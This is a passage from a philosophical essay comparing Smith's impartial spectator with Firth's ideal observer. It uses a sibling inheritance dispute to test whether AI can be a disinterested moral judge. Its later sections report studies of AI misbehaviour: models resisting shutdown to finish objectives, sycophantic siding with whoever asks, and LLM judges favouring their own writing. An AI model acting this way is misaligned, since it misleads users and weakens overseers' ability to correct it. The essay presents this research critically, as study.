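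The narrow circle leaves some people out. Hume thought that a statesman's character must often be judged by the welfare of his whole country, but not by the welfare of other countries. Loeb (2018), in *Stability and Justification, Another Look*, answers the philosopher Erin Kelly's related worry that theories based on sentiment can endorse judgments which fail to give everyone full sympathetic attention. People care more for members of their own group, and a standard based on their sympathies may carry the same preference.

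### How Smith's spectator differs from Firth's observer

Smith asked for much less knowledge than Firth did. His spectator is "well-informed", and Ben-Moshe points out that the amount of information needed depends on the case. To judge the house, a spectator needs to know about the nursing, the rent and any promises, but not the number of bricks. Smith did not define a relevant fact, so Firth could repeat his complaint that nobody can pick out the relevant ones in advance. Ben-Moshe thinks it reasonable to leave the requirement open-ended. He concedes that a complicated political decision might need more information than any human could handle, and adds that utilitarians face the same difficulty.

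Smith's spectator and Firth's observer differ less over feeling than the encyclopedia suggests when it describes Firth's observer as detached from emotion. Firth excluded only emotions directed at particular individuals as such, and Smith also excluded feelings that arise from a stake or from blind favouritism. But Smith gave the remaining feelings a role in judgment. His spectator reaches a verdict by imagining being the carer, the parent and the other sibling, and seeing which of their feelings remain afterwards. Firth's observer must also imagine everything vividly, but Firth did not say that it approves of people by coming to share their feelings.

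Smith's spectator also stays within human limits. Ben-Moshe objects that Firth idealised his observer so far that people can't tell how it would react, or why its reactions should move them. Ben-Moshe calls Smith's theory "modest" because ordinary people can build the spectator's position out of their own experience. Smith expected them to keep correcting it all their lives without finishing.

A spectator with a human background can also allow for local customs. Smith remarked that manners considered very polite in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and that spending which seemed very frugal in a Polish nobleman would seem extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. He thought a nation's manners were usually those best suited to its situation. Ben-Moshe counts this allowance for custom as an advantage over Firth's theory, which can't easily give local standards any authority. In the siblings'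 case, what families around them normally expect of grown children would be able to affect what is fair.

### An ordinary bystander or an ideal

Frazer, following the Smith scholar T. D. Campbell (not the Campbell who defends a benevolent ideal observer), says that Smith's "impartial spectator" usually refers to any ordinary person watching people with whom they have no special connection, in a matter that doesn't affect them, rather than to a less powerful version of Firth's imaginary observer. Everybody is regularly in this position. People need to imagine a spectator only when they judge themselves, their friends or their family. On this reading, the siblings should look for an actual neighbour with no stake before they try to imagine a perfect one. A similar thought may attract people to proposals such as Tomczak's for an AI to act as the spectator.

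Ben-Moshe puts more weight on the ideal. He cites Smith's description of the judge as "a man in general" and a representative of mankind, which no actual neighbour is. Smith also wrote that a wise and virtuous man tries to copy an "archetype of perfection" and always falls short. Such a man would not always fall short of an ordinary bystander. In parts of the book Smith was plainly looking for what is right and proper to do, though readers who want to treat it as psychology can point to a footnote in which he said he was investigating a matter of fact, not a matter of right.

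The phrases about mankind come from a passage that Smith added to the second edition and replaced in the sixth. The change does little to support the bystander reading, because in the sixth edition Smith describes an appeal from actual onlookers to a "supposed impartial and well-informed spectator". The two readings seem to describe different stages of one account. Frazer is right that bystanders are often disinterested without effort, and that Smith began with them. But a neighbour who has heard only the carer's side is also a bystander, and Smith would not have treated her verdict as final.

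### Whether the spectator inherits local prejudice

Someone with no stake can still hold a prejudice that everyone around her shares. Suppose that the carer is a daughter, and that the siblings live where people expect daughters to do the nursing. The neighbour knows the facts and gains nothing either way. But when she imagines being the parent, she feels only mild gratitude, because she has learned from her society to expect this care from a daughter. Since she judges by that feeling, she finds the daughter's wish for a larger share excessive.

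The political theorist David Golemboski calls this the problem of parochialism, and Richardson collects the main reasons to think Smith is open to it. Samuel Fleischacker argues that conscience defends people against their neighbours' mistakes by applying the neighbours' own standards with better information and less favouritism. If it used other standards, the neighbours would not recognise its verdicts as an answer to their complaints. Conscience can therefore correct how a community applies its standards, but it usually cannot correct the standards themselves. Gilbert Harman adds that even an impartial onlooker wants others to share her feelings, so she will imagine reacting in ways that they could go along with, and convention is her best evidence of what those are.

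Smith knew that custom could corrupt judgment. Parents in ancient Athens left unwanted babies outdoors to die, sometimes merely because a child would be inconvenient. Smith supposed that the practice began in times of desperate poverty, when it was more excusable, and that custom kept it going. He noted with dismay that even Plato and Aristotle had accepted it. He also worried that people foolishly admire the rich and despise the poor.

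Better information is one remedy available to him. Fleischacker suggests that Americans who knew more about Africans, and who noticed how well contempt for them served slave owners, might have given up that contempt. But he doubts that facts alone would often be enough, because prejudiced people can interpret even a despised group's virtues as vices. A critic could also turn a society's own principles against its practices. If the siblings' neighbours say that hard work deserves payment, the critic can ask why a daughter's hard work does not. Golemboski points out that this fails when the prejudice is itself one of the society's principles.

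Ben-Moshe's more ambitious reply is that people first develop a spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly, and can then develop a universal one who judges those standards. Even slaveholders accept that they should be impartial between one slaveholder and another. The universal spectator extends this impartiality to everyone an act affects. People develop this second spectator by learning more about those they have excluded, imagining themselves in those people's situation, and later imagining being those people in that situation, until they see the others' interests as equal to their own.

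Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton (1725–1807), an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton rejected the claim that African women were savages without finer feelings, and described the modesty and delicacy he had seen while living among Africans. He told of a crewman who threw a crying baby overboard, and expected every mother who read it to feel for the enslaved. The case shows that somebody could make the change using the materials Smith describes, but not how often to expect it. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that Newton's religious conversion may explain part of the change, and other captains presumably saw much the same things and kept trading. A slaveholder who never tries to imagine being a slave won't find the limits of his impartiality arbitrary.

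The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen favours what he calls open impartiality over closed impartiality. Under closed impartiality, a judge needs to consider only the views of people within the group. This can remove the influence of personal interests and grudges, but it leaves beliefs shared by the whole group unexamined. Open impartiality also brings in the views of disinterested people from elsewhere, who may notice a prejudice that everyone in the group shares. Sen finds this idea in Smith's advice to examine our conduct as "any other fair and impartial spectator" would, since that spectator could come from outside the group.

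Golemboski reads Smith as a theorist of closed impartiality because, on Smith's account, people learn to judge from those around them. Richardson replies that this learning never stops and that the people around us can include foreigners, so someone who wants to share a newcomer's feelings and deserve the newcomer's approval has a reason to reconsider local standards. The reply makes good use of Smith's psychology, but the same wish could lead a fair-minded person to adopt a newcomer's prejudices. David Thunder raised a similar objection to Golemboski's own solution, a conscience that can apply several communities' standards. He argued that having more standards helps only people who can already tell better ones from worse. Richardson accepts that outside views make improvement possible but do not guarantee it.

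For the siblings, open impartiality would mean describing the case to people from places where sons do much of the nursing, or where families routinely pay relatives for care. These people have no more at stake than the neighbour has, but they take different things for granted, so they might ask at once why the daughter's six years count for so little. They could also share the neighbour's mistake. Smith believed that all "savage" nations abandoned infants, so an Athenian who consulted foreigners might have found many who saw nothing wrong with the practice. And if the outsiders disagree with the neighbours, the siblings still have to decide whose reaction is distorted. They could check whether each group would keep its view after learning exactly what the nursing involved and seriously imagining having done it.

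## The argument that an AI with no stake is a better moral judge

The neighbour and the foreigners will own none of the house whatever they decide, and neither will an AI. Partly for this reason, several computer scientists and philosophers have thought that a machine could make better moral judgments than people do. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. A personal stake distorts moral judgment.
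2. An AI has no stake.
3. In other respects, an AI is at least as good a judge as a person.
4. So an AI is a better moral judge than a person who has a stake.

The argument favours the AI only over people who have a stake. It gives the siblings a reason to prefer the AI to their aunt, their solicitor and themselves, but not to a neighbour who has no connection to the family and nothing to gain. The argument still matters because few neighbours will read six years of somebody else's diaries.

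Premise 2 depends on how current AI systems behave. It is false if a system favours whichever answer keeps it in use or earns its owner more money. Premise 3 could be false for more reasons. An AI might know less about the family than a person does, or be unable to imagine the situations it knows about. Judging well might require sympathy that the AI lacks. The AI might also have the wrong values, as some disinterested people evidently do, since they disagree with one another. Even if the AI is the better judge, it does not follow that the siblings should do as it advises.

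### What a stake does to human judgment

Good evidence supports Premise 1. In an experiment by the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis, people said how much pay would be fair for ten hours of work. On average, they said $35.24 if they had done the work themselves and $30.29 if someone else had, so they valued their own work about 16 per cent more highly. If the carer inflated the value of the nursing by the same proportion, the claim on the house would grow from 60,000 to nearly 70,000.

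The same ten hours can't deserve two different payments just because of who is answering, so at least one of the averages must be wrong. The gap doesn't show which one, since people may have been too generous to themselves or too mean to the other person.

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993), undergraduates and law students at two universities played the opposing parties in a lawsuit over a motor accident and tried to settle it before trial. They estimated what the claim was worth and said what settlement would be fair. Both answers were biased towards the student's own side, and the size of the bias strongly predicted failure to settle.

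The students don't seem to have been cynical about this. Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that the students cared more about reaching a settlement they considered fair than about maximizing their expected payout. Their bias also affected their estimates of the claim's value, which is a factual matter, and a negotiator who misjudges it is likely to bargain badly. So the stake seems to have changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to say.

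Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a series of these experiments and trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which the two sides treat the same facts differently. In the siblings' case, the carer would dwell on getting up four times a night and the other sibling on six years without rent, though both could be trying hard to be fair. The paper also describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where the same bias appeared among people who bargain over real money.

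This supports premise 1, but one of their findings also weakens the case for replacing human judges. When experimenters reduced the bias, fewer negotiations broke down. A person with a stake can therefore become a fairer judge without giving up the stake. The AI will have less of an advantage over a sibling who has honestly tried to list the weak points in their own case than over one who hasn't.

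### Why removing a stake can leave a larger error

Removing a judge's stake doesn't always improve the verdict, though Premise 1 might seem to imply that it does. A stake can cancel out another mistake, as the following hypothetical figures illustrate.

Suppose that the fair share for the carer is 165,000, the figure that allows for the free rent. Call a judge's error the amount by which the judge's award to the carer exceeds this, and treat it as a sum of three shifts:

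error = shift from stake + shift from ignorance + shift from wrong weights

An uncle has lent money to the other sibling and is more likely to get it back if that sibling inherits more. This moves his figure 12,000 away from the carer. Not knowing about the rent moves it 15,000 towards the carer. He also prices the nursing at 11,000 a year instead of the correct 10,000, which adds 6,000 to the carer's claim and, once the siblings have split what is left of the house, 3,000 to the carer's share. An aunt makes the same two mistakes but is fond of the carer, so her stake moves her figure towards the carer.

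| Judge | Stake | Ignorance | Wrong weights | Total error | Carer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncle | −12,000 | +15,000 | +3,000 | +6,000 | 171,000 |
| Aunt | +12,000 | +15,000 | +3,000 | +30,000 | 195,000 |
| AI with no stake | 0 | +15,000 | +3,000 | +18,000 | 183,000 |

The AI is as well informed as the uncle and has the same values, so it satisfies premise 3. Although it has no stake, its error is three times as large as the uncle's, but smaller than the aunt's. If families are equally likely to consult an uncle or an aunt, the average size of the human error is 18,000, the same as the AI's. The AI therefore gets no closer to the fair figure on average, though it is more predictable, which is worth something.

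Now suppose somebody tells all three about the rent. The uncle's error becomes 9,000 in the other sibling's favour and the aunt's becomes 15,000 in the carer's favour, so their average error is 12,000. The AI's error falls to 3,000. Having no stake therefore helps most when a judge knows the facts and has roughly the right values, and it may help very little if the judge is badly wrong about either.

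The sum is a simplification. If a stake works by making people evaluate information selectively, as the bargaining experiments suggest, then removing it should also remove some of the ignorance, which helps the argument. But the uncle has a motive to ask whether the carer paid rent, and a judge who doesn't mind who wins may never think of the question. Courts rely on a similar motive when they let each side look for the facts that help it.

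The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3. Most people who have proposed machines as moral judges or advisers have recognized this, but they disagree widely about where the machine's values should come from.

### Robots as saints

Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper that began as a workshop talk in 1991, asked what it would take to program a robot to behave ethically. He started with theories that judge actions by their results. A robot that followed one would need a way to describe the situation, list possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and score the outcomes. Gips wrote the score as

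∑ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is how well things go for person i and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. An altruist gives herself 0 and everyone else some positive weight.

The altruist's zero expresses having no welfare of one's own at stake, but it doesn't determine the other weights. A robot that gives itself 0 could give each sibling 1, or it could give sons 2 and daughters 1. It could also give its owner more than anyone else, in which case it would have a stake through someone it favours. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Gips dismissed as "laws for slaves", don't include the zero, since they require a robot to protect its own existence as long as this doesn't conflict with protecting or obeying humans.

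Gips thought a robot might be able to live as a strict utilitarian, which hardly any human can do. A strict utilitarian who is about to eat in a restaurant has to ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children, and has to keep asking such questions all day. A government or a rich philanthropist might build thousands of these robotic moral saints and send them out to help. Gips wondered whether anyone would like the results, and suggested that such a robot might serve best as an adviser.

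Gips also acknowledged that nobody knows how to measure people's happiness so that it can be added up, or even compared. He thought rules looked more promising, and considered a list of ten by Bernard Gert, whose definition of impartiality came up earlier. But Gert permits someone to break a rule when an impartial rational person could publicly allow it. Gips admitted that such a person would be tough to program, and the exception makes the method circular, because a programmer would need a model of an impartial judge in order to build one.

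### Machines without an evolutionary past

The philosopher Eric Dietrich gave premise 1 a biological basis. In his 2011 chapter *Homo sapiens 2.0*, he argues that people can improve morally only up to a point, because evolution left them with strong preferences for their kin, for their own group and for mating. He blames these preferences for much child abuse, racism and rape. Some of that account is contested, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people find it hard to stop favouring their own. A machine wouldn't share this evolutionary history, so it wouldn't have these preferences.

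Dietrich didn't think this was enough to make a machine moral. He described moral growth as a "Copernican turn", in which a person realises that others have hopes and fears as she does, and that since she matters, they must matter too. He thought this turn required sympathy as well as intelligence, and that a machine that made it would make it completely. Humans took thousands of years to see that slavery was wrong, but he expected the machine to know this as soon as it considered the idea. He concluded that humanity has a duty to build such machines and then bring about its own extinction.

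Few readers will accept Dietrich's final conclusion, and they can reject his argument well before that point. Sympathy requires consciousness, which Dietrich says will come "for free" with human-level intelligence, since humans have both. But this shows only that the two can occur together. The Copernican turn also poses a difficulty, because it begins with the thought that one matters oneself and extends this to others. A machine that wanted nothing for itself might have nothing to extend. If so, the machine that best satisfies premise 2 would be the least able to become moral in the way Dietrich describes.

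### Learning a principle from experts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built working systems following W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson object that people are likely to stress whichever duty helps them rationalise acting in their own interests. For example, someone who promised to clear his parents' gutters and then gets a call from a stranded friend may put gratitude to the friend first because he doesn't want to work in the rain.

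To solve this problem, the Andersons had a computer find the principle. They took a common medical dilemma in which a patient refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The doctor has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, and to do good. The Andersons scored each option on each of these three duties, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for a strong affirmation.

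In one example, a patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic for long-standing religious reasons, and risks complications that probably won't be severe. Accepting his decision scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Trying again to change his mind scores −1, +1 and +1 on the same three duties. Medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

The scoring allows 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the computer the right answers to four, and from these it derived a principle that gave the right answers to the other 14. Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good. They believe nobody had stated this principle before. They used it in a program that advises on such dilemmas,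 and in another that decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to tell a supervisor about a refusal.

This is a real result, though a small one. "Right" here means matching what the Andersons took to be the consensus of medical ethicists, so the computer could show that the experts' judgments fit a simple rule but not that the experts were correct. The machine's lack of a stake helps in applying the rule, because a tired doctor who wants to go home can't bend it. But she may still score the case, and her wish to leave might lead her to judge the patient's decision fully autonomous.

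Anderson and Anderson would keep machines out of activities where ethicists don't agree on the right way to behave. This sensible restriction would probably exclude the case of the siblings' house.

### The artificial moral advisor

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) take the values from the user instead. They begin with failures that people would recognise by their own standards. Somebody who cares about the environment wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of, or where the contents of the nearest bin will end up. A shopper who cares about hens picks the eggs with the nicest picture on the box. Both have what they consider the right aim but lack the time and information to act on it.

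The proposed software would work much like an app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby, except that some of the criteria would be moral. It would gather information, model it according to criteria the user has supplied, work out which option best meets them, and report the answer. A strict utilitarian's advisor would compare only expected benefits, while a religious user's advisor would weigh those benefits against other requirements.

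Many people couldn't state their criteria, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software could ask them about particular situations and infer rules from their answers. A user who just wants to be a good Catholic could instead choose a version that a Catholic expert had set up. The software might also rank several options instead of naming one, and consider a partner's values when a decision affects the partner.

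"The Artificial Moral Advisor" presents its advisor as a version of Firth's ideal observer that keeps only some of the traits and is neither omniscient nor omnipercipient. Firth's observer needs no test of relevance because it knows everything, but software that has to produce an answer does, and the user's values provide it. If the user cares about animals, the advisor looks up how a restaurant's suppliers treat them, and if the user cares about wages, it looks up what the waiters earn.

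The advisor is consistent, in that the same criteria, facts and request always produce the same advice. It is dispassionate because it has no emotions, though it could advise the user on which emotions to cultivate. It isn't normal in Firth's sense, since it isn't a person. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that a normal person will be using it, so the person and the software together meet this condition.

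It is also disinterested, "unless specifically instructed" otherwise. The other sibling could tell it to put the other sibling first, and it would look for the best way to do so. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that advice given under such an instruction would no longer count as moral on a definition based on disinterest.

The software's advice has none of Firth's absolutism. It always has the form "if these are your principles, you should do this". Giubilini and Savulescu think relativism is a mistake, but they take values from the user because people disagree about morality and because they want to respect the user's autonomy. They also hope that users will improve. Someone who gives the software utilitarian principles might learn that he ought to give half his income to charity. He could then revise his principles, or his view of what he owes, until the two fit together in what philosophers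 call reflective equilibrium.

An advisor that accepted any values would be as useful to a psychopath as to a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore add "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of moral experts would help to set. For example, the software might never advise killing or stealing. This would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, such as defending someone from an attacker, but users would know about this limitation and could decide for themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu compare the filters to the laws of a liberal society, which protect life whether or not every citizen agrees with the reasons.

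This design seems good for choosing eggs, but much less useful for settling a dispute. Suppose each sibling had an advisor. The carer believes that unpaid nursing creates a debt, so the carer's advisor looks up what such care is worth, subtracts the rent, and suggests 165,000. The other sibling believes that children should respect a parent's will, so that sibling's advisor suggests 150,000. Both programs have worked as designed, neither has a stake, and no filter has stopped either of them, but the siblings are no closer to agreement.

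The experiments on bargaining make this problem worse. If people's ideas of fairness lean towards their own side, self-interest has already shaped the criteria a user enters. The program will then accurately apply a principle that favours the user, even though it has no stake itself. The charity example has the same weakness. In Giubilini and Savulescu's version, the user decides that giving half his income is too much and agrees to give a third. He may be right, but he also keeps the difference. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that users would assess the advisor's answers by the same moral criteria they had given it, but reply that a surprising answer can still make someone think again. It can, but a person with money at stake may reconsider mainly the answers that would cost him money.

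### Predicting what better-informed people would say

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) draw the values from many people and then try to correct those values. They describe a transplant surgeon who got a call at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney of a donor who had died in a car crash. He was half asleep, had no time to look at the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Favouritism, which is a kind of stake, was one of his problems, but ignorance and confusion were at least as serious.

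Their method has several steps:

1. Researchers ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They tidy the list, removing duplicates and adding features that ethicists consider relevant.
3. They ask new participants whether the revised list is right.
4. They present pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as a patient with more dependants and one with a longer life expectancy, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants may also choose to flip a coin, which indicates that they see no important difference.
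5. Machine learning builds a model that predicts each participant's choices and identifies the features behind them.

In the team's early surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should make no difference. Almost everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. They disagreed about whether criminal records should count, and whether it should matter how many children or elderly relatives depended on the patient.

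So far the model predicts only what people choose. The next task is to predict what they would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial, which is how Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg define an ideal observer. They draw on US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who claimed in the 1970s that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. Researchers could give some participants more information than others and measure how much the extra information changes their answers. They could also compare choices between patients described by three features with choices between patients described by nine, and look for signs of confusion.

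Bias needs different treatment. Researchers can hide a patient's race from the model, but a postal code may reveal it indirectly. They could also compare how often the model gives the kidney to otherwise similar black and white patients, and adjust it to remove any gap.

If the surgeon had a model trained on his own earlier choices, he could check his decision against it. He would have grounds for more confidence if the two matched, and a reason to stop and think, or to ask a colleague if there was time, if they didn't. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the model's output only as evidence, and they would leave the decision with the doctor.

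Of all these proposals, this one does most to address the three errors together. Its disinterest comes from the people surveyed rather than from the AI. They have no connection to either patient, so they are already spectators, and the AI combines thousands of their judgments and has them ready at three in the morning. A comparable model for inheritance could draw on people who will never see the siblings' house, and it wouldn't matter much whether the software itself had interests, as long as they didn't affect its predictions.

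The corrections are mostly still plans, though, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they haven't tested all of them. They also acknowledge that it can be hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to context. The corrections for bias rely on participants to say which features are irrelevant. So if nearly everyone surveyed thought a daughter's nursing deserved less than a son's, the method would record this as one of their values and provide no basis for removing it.

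### An AI as Smith's spectator

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, hopes that AI could help with this kind of shared prejudice. People build Smith's inner spectator from their own experience, which covers only a small part of how humans live. A model trained on material from many societies would have far more to draw on. Someone who suspected a bias in their own judgment could consult the model as a second, external spectator of their conduct.

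He puts the idea forward cautiously and raises most of the objections himself. An AI that knew only its users' own society couldn't usefully act as a spectator, and its advice might amplify their mistakes in a feedback loop. When the inner and outer spectators disagreed, people might have no way to tell which was better justified, even if the AI could explain how it reached its answer. He also doubts that present systems can sympathise with anyone. He suggests that artificial agents might at least give people hints about how others see their actions, while people remain responsible for what they do.

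A hint could still mislead the siblings. Suppose an AI has learned about family care mainly from people who expect daughters to provide it, and it agrees with the neighbour that the daughter's claim is excessive. Knowing that neither the AI nor the neighbour has anything to gain, the siblings may count these as two independent opinions, even though both come from the same expectation that daughters will provide care.

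## Whether present AI systems are disinterested

The siblings' trust in the AI depends on premise 2, that an AI has no stake. People who say this may mean any of three things:

- The system has no welfare. Nothing can go well or badly for it, so it has nothing to protect.
- The system has no goals of its own. It isn't trying to bring anything about beyond what a user has asked for.
- The system favours no party. Its verdict doesn't depend on who in particular will benefit.

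A system can have no welfare and still pursue a goal or favour someone. A chess program presumably has no welfare, yet it chooses moves that lead to winning. Suppose the carer builds a spreadsheet that divides the house and adds 20,000 to any row with the carer's name in it. The spreadsheet has no welfare or goals, but it favours the carer. A human judge with a mortgage and a family does have welfare to protect, and may still favour neither sibling. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI has welfare, but the siblings can leave that question open because they need an adviser that favours neither of them.

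Firth's definition of disinterest needs adapting before anyone can apply it to software. It rules out desires that rest on a particular property, such as "being related to me". If an AI has no desires, it passes automatically, as does the carer's spreadsheet. A more useful test applies the same structure to verdicts instead of desires. The tester changes one particular fact, such as the carer's name, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes. Changing the name in the spreadsheet removes the extra 20,000. In much of the research on favouritism in AI, researchers effectively run this test by changing the person asking, the author of a text or the company under discussion.

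### Self-protection and other goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes mounting evidence of self-preserving behaviour in AI systems and cites a study in which models resisted shutdown when they still had objectives to complete. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this behaviour. A model that has learned from human writing may be imitating human drives. Or a system might resist shutdown just to finish its task, since staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. Neither explanation requires the system to have any welfare or to care about itself.

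An AI's task can also distort its verdict when the AI is not protecting itself. If an AI mediator's task were to get both siblings to sign an agreement today, it might adjust its figure in favour of whichever sibling seemed more likely to walk out. It would gain nothing for itself, but its figure would no longer depend only on what is fair.

### Siding with whoever is asking

The best evidence that present systems favour a party comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said that the writer was not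 at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

That doesn't yet show favouritism, because the models might simply have different moral standards from Reddit's users. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, dealt with this problem by testing both sides of a quarrel. They collected 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They then asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions, allowing only "wrong" or "not wrong". A model's score was

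pairs in which it clears both narrators ÷ all pairs

and the average was 48 per cent. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. A Gemini model cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, whereas GPT-4o cleared both.

Another post in the collection resembles the siblings' case. The writer expected their brother's business to pay them while they looked after their sick mother, and the forum's users disapproved. GPT-5 called the expectation misplaced, saying the brother had no obligation to pay unless a policy required it. GPT-4o replied that the writer's frustration was understandable and that they seemed to have acted from a genuine wish to be there for their mother.

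Clearing both narrators isn't always a mistake, since in some quarrels nobody has done anything wrong. A model that was lenient towards everyone would often clear both without favouring the person asking, so the 48 per cent may partly reflect general leniency. A model that decided each verdict by coin toss would clear both narrators in a quarter of the pairs. To separate favouritism from leniency, researchers would need to compare these verdicts with verdicts on the same people when an outsider describes the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting posts in the third person as one of several remedies for sycophancy, and reported mixed success.

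Some of the measured rate may also come from errors in the test. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, Wang audited the benchmark and found that 52 per cent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewritten post leaves out what the mother said, she may have done nothing wrong in that version. When Wang used only the faithful pairs, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, cleared both sides in 49 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

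Newer models still do this, though how often depends on how people reach them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to four models in spring 2026. They sent the same posts through the interface that programmers use and through the consumer apps, and counted how often each system cleared both narrators:

| Model | Programmers' interface | Consumer app |
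| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The posts were identical, so lost details can't explain the gaps between the two columns. Random variation doesn't seem to explain them either, since 91 per cent of the pairs got the same classification in all three runs through the apps. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but their experiment couldn't test this, and DeepSeek's result is in the opposite direction. The siblings would probably use an app, so a reassuring result from the programmers' interface might not apply to them.

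They could run their own test, asking for a figure instead of a verdict so that leniency is less of a problem. Each sibling would describe the same facts in a separate conversation and ask what their own fair share is. If the AI told the carer 180,000 and the other sibling 150,000, the shares would total 330,000 for a house worth 300,000. The extra 30,000 would be due to who was asking. The siblings would also have to use the same tone, because *SyPS* (2026) finds that sycophancy also depends on cues such as the user's confidence, distress or desire for validation.

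An AI that wanted the asker to come out ahead would not be disinterested on Firth's definition, since "the person asking me" contains the word "me". It would be like a barrister who will represent either sibling in a dispute over a house, then argues for whichever one hired her. She favours neither sibling by name and treats every client the same way, but nobody would ask her to judge the dispute. A general wish to leave every user content would pass Firth's test, but an AI that sides with whoever is asking gives no weight to the other sibling's discontent until that sibling starts a conversation. Even if the AI wants nothing, it fails Firth's separate requirement of consistency, because it reacts differently to the same division of the house depending on who asks.

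Training probably explains much of this favouritism. Developers train models partly on records of which answers people prefer, and Cheng and colleagues found that these records favour sycophantic answers. In the second experiment of the 2025 study, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They nevertheless rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company can therefore profit from sycophancy even if no one there intends it.

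### Favouring a model's own writing

Developers often use one AI model to grade the answers of others, and many studies have found that such judges tend to prefer their own answers. Measuring this is harder than it sounds, since a model may rate its own answer higher because the answer really is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score with a trusted outside score for the same answer:

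bias = judge's score for its own answer − trusted score for that answer

Suppose a judge gives its own answer 9 out of 10 and a rival's answer 7. If the trusted score for the judge's answer is also 9, the judge shows no bias towards itself, despite the two-point gap. If the trusted score is 8, the bias is one point.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar check to medical questions, using a panel of other models as the outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. However, the effect varies between models and tasks. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38 per cent to +90 per cent on one set of questions, so some models marked their own work down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies which found that the preference can also extend to related models.

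Self-preference violates Firth's definition if a model favours a text because of the particular property of having written it, but not if it favours the text only for a general property, such as a plain, orderly style. Firth's test would be to change only the judge's belief about who wrote the text. The medical study came close to doing this by telling the judges which model had written each answer. The researchers had expected the bias to grow, but it shrank by about eight per cent. Perhaps a judge's belief that it wrote an answer matters little, or perhaps the judges could already recognise their own writing, an ability that earlier research has linked to self-preference. Mislabelling the answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

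Either way, the siblings have a practical reason to be careful. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines this bias in recruitment, where a company's model may be reading applications that the same model helped to write. Similarly, the carer might use an AI to polish an account of the six years and then submit it to the same AI for judgment, while the other sibling writes unaided. The carer's account could then have an advantage unrelated to the nursing. Hiding the siblings' names would not remove this advantage, because the cue is in the prose. They could reduce the risk by having the same person, or a different AI, rewrite both accounts.

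### Leaning towards the developer

An AI might also favour the company that built it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They published their plan before running the main tests. They used 25 kinds of prompt, such as asking whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was.

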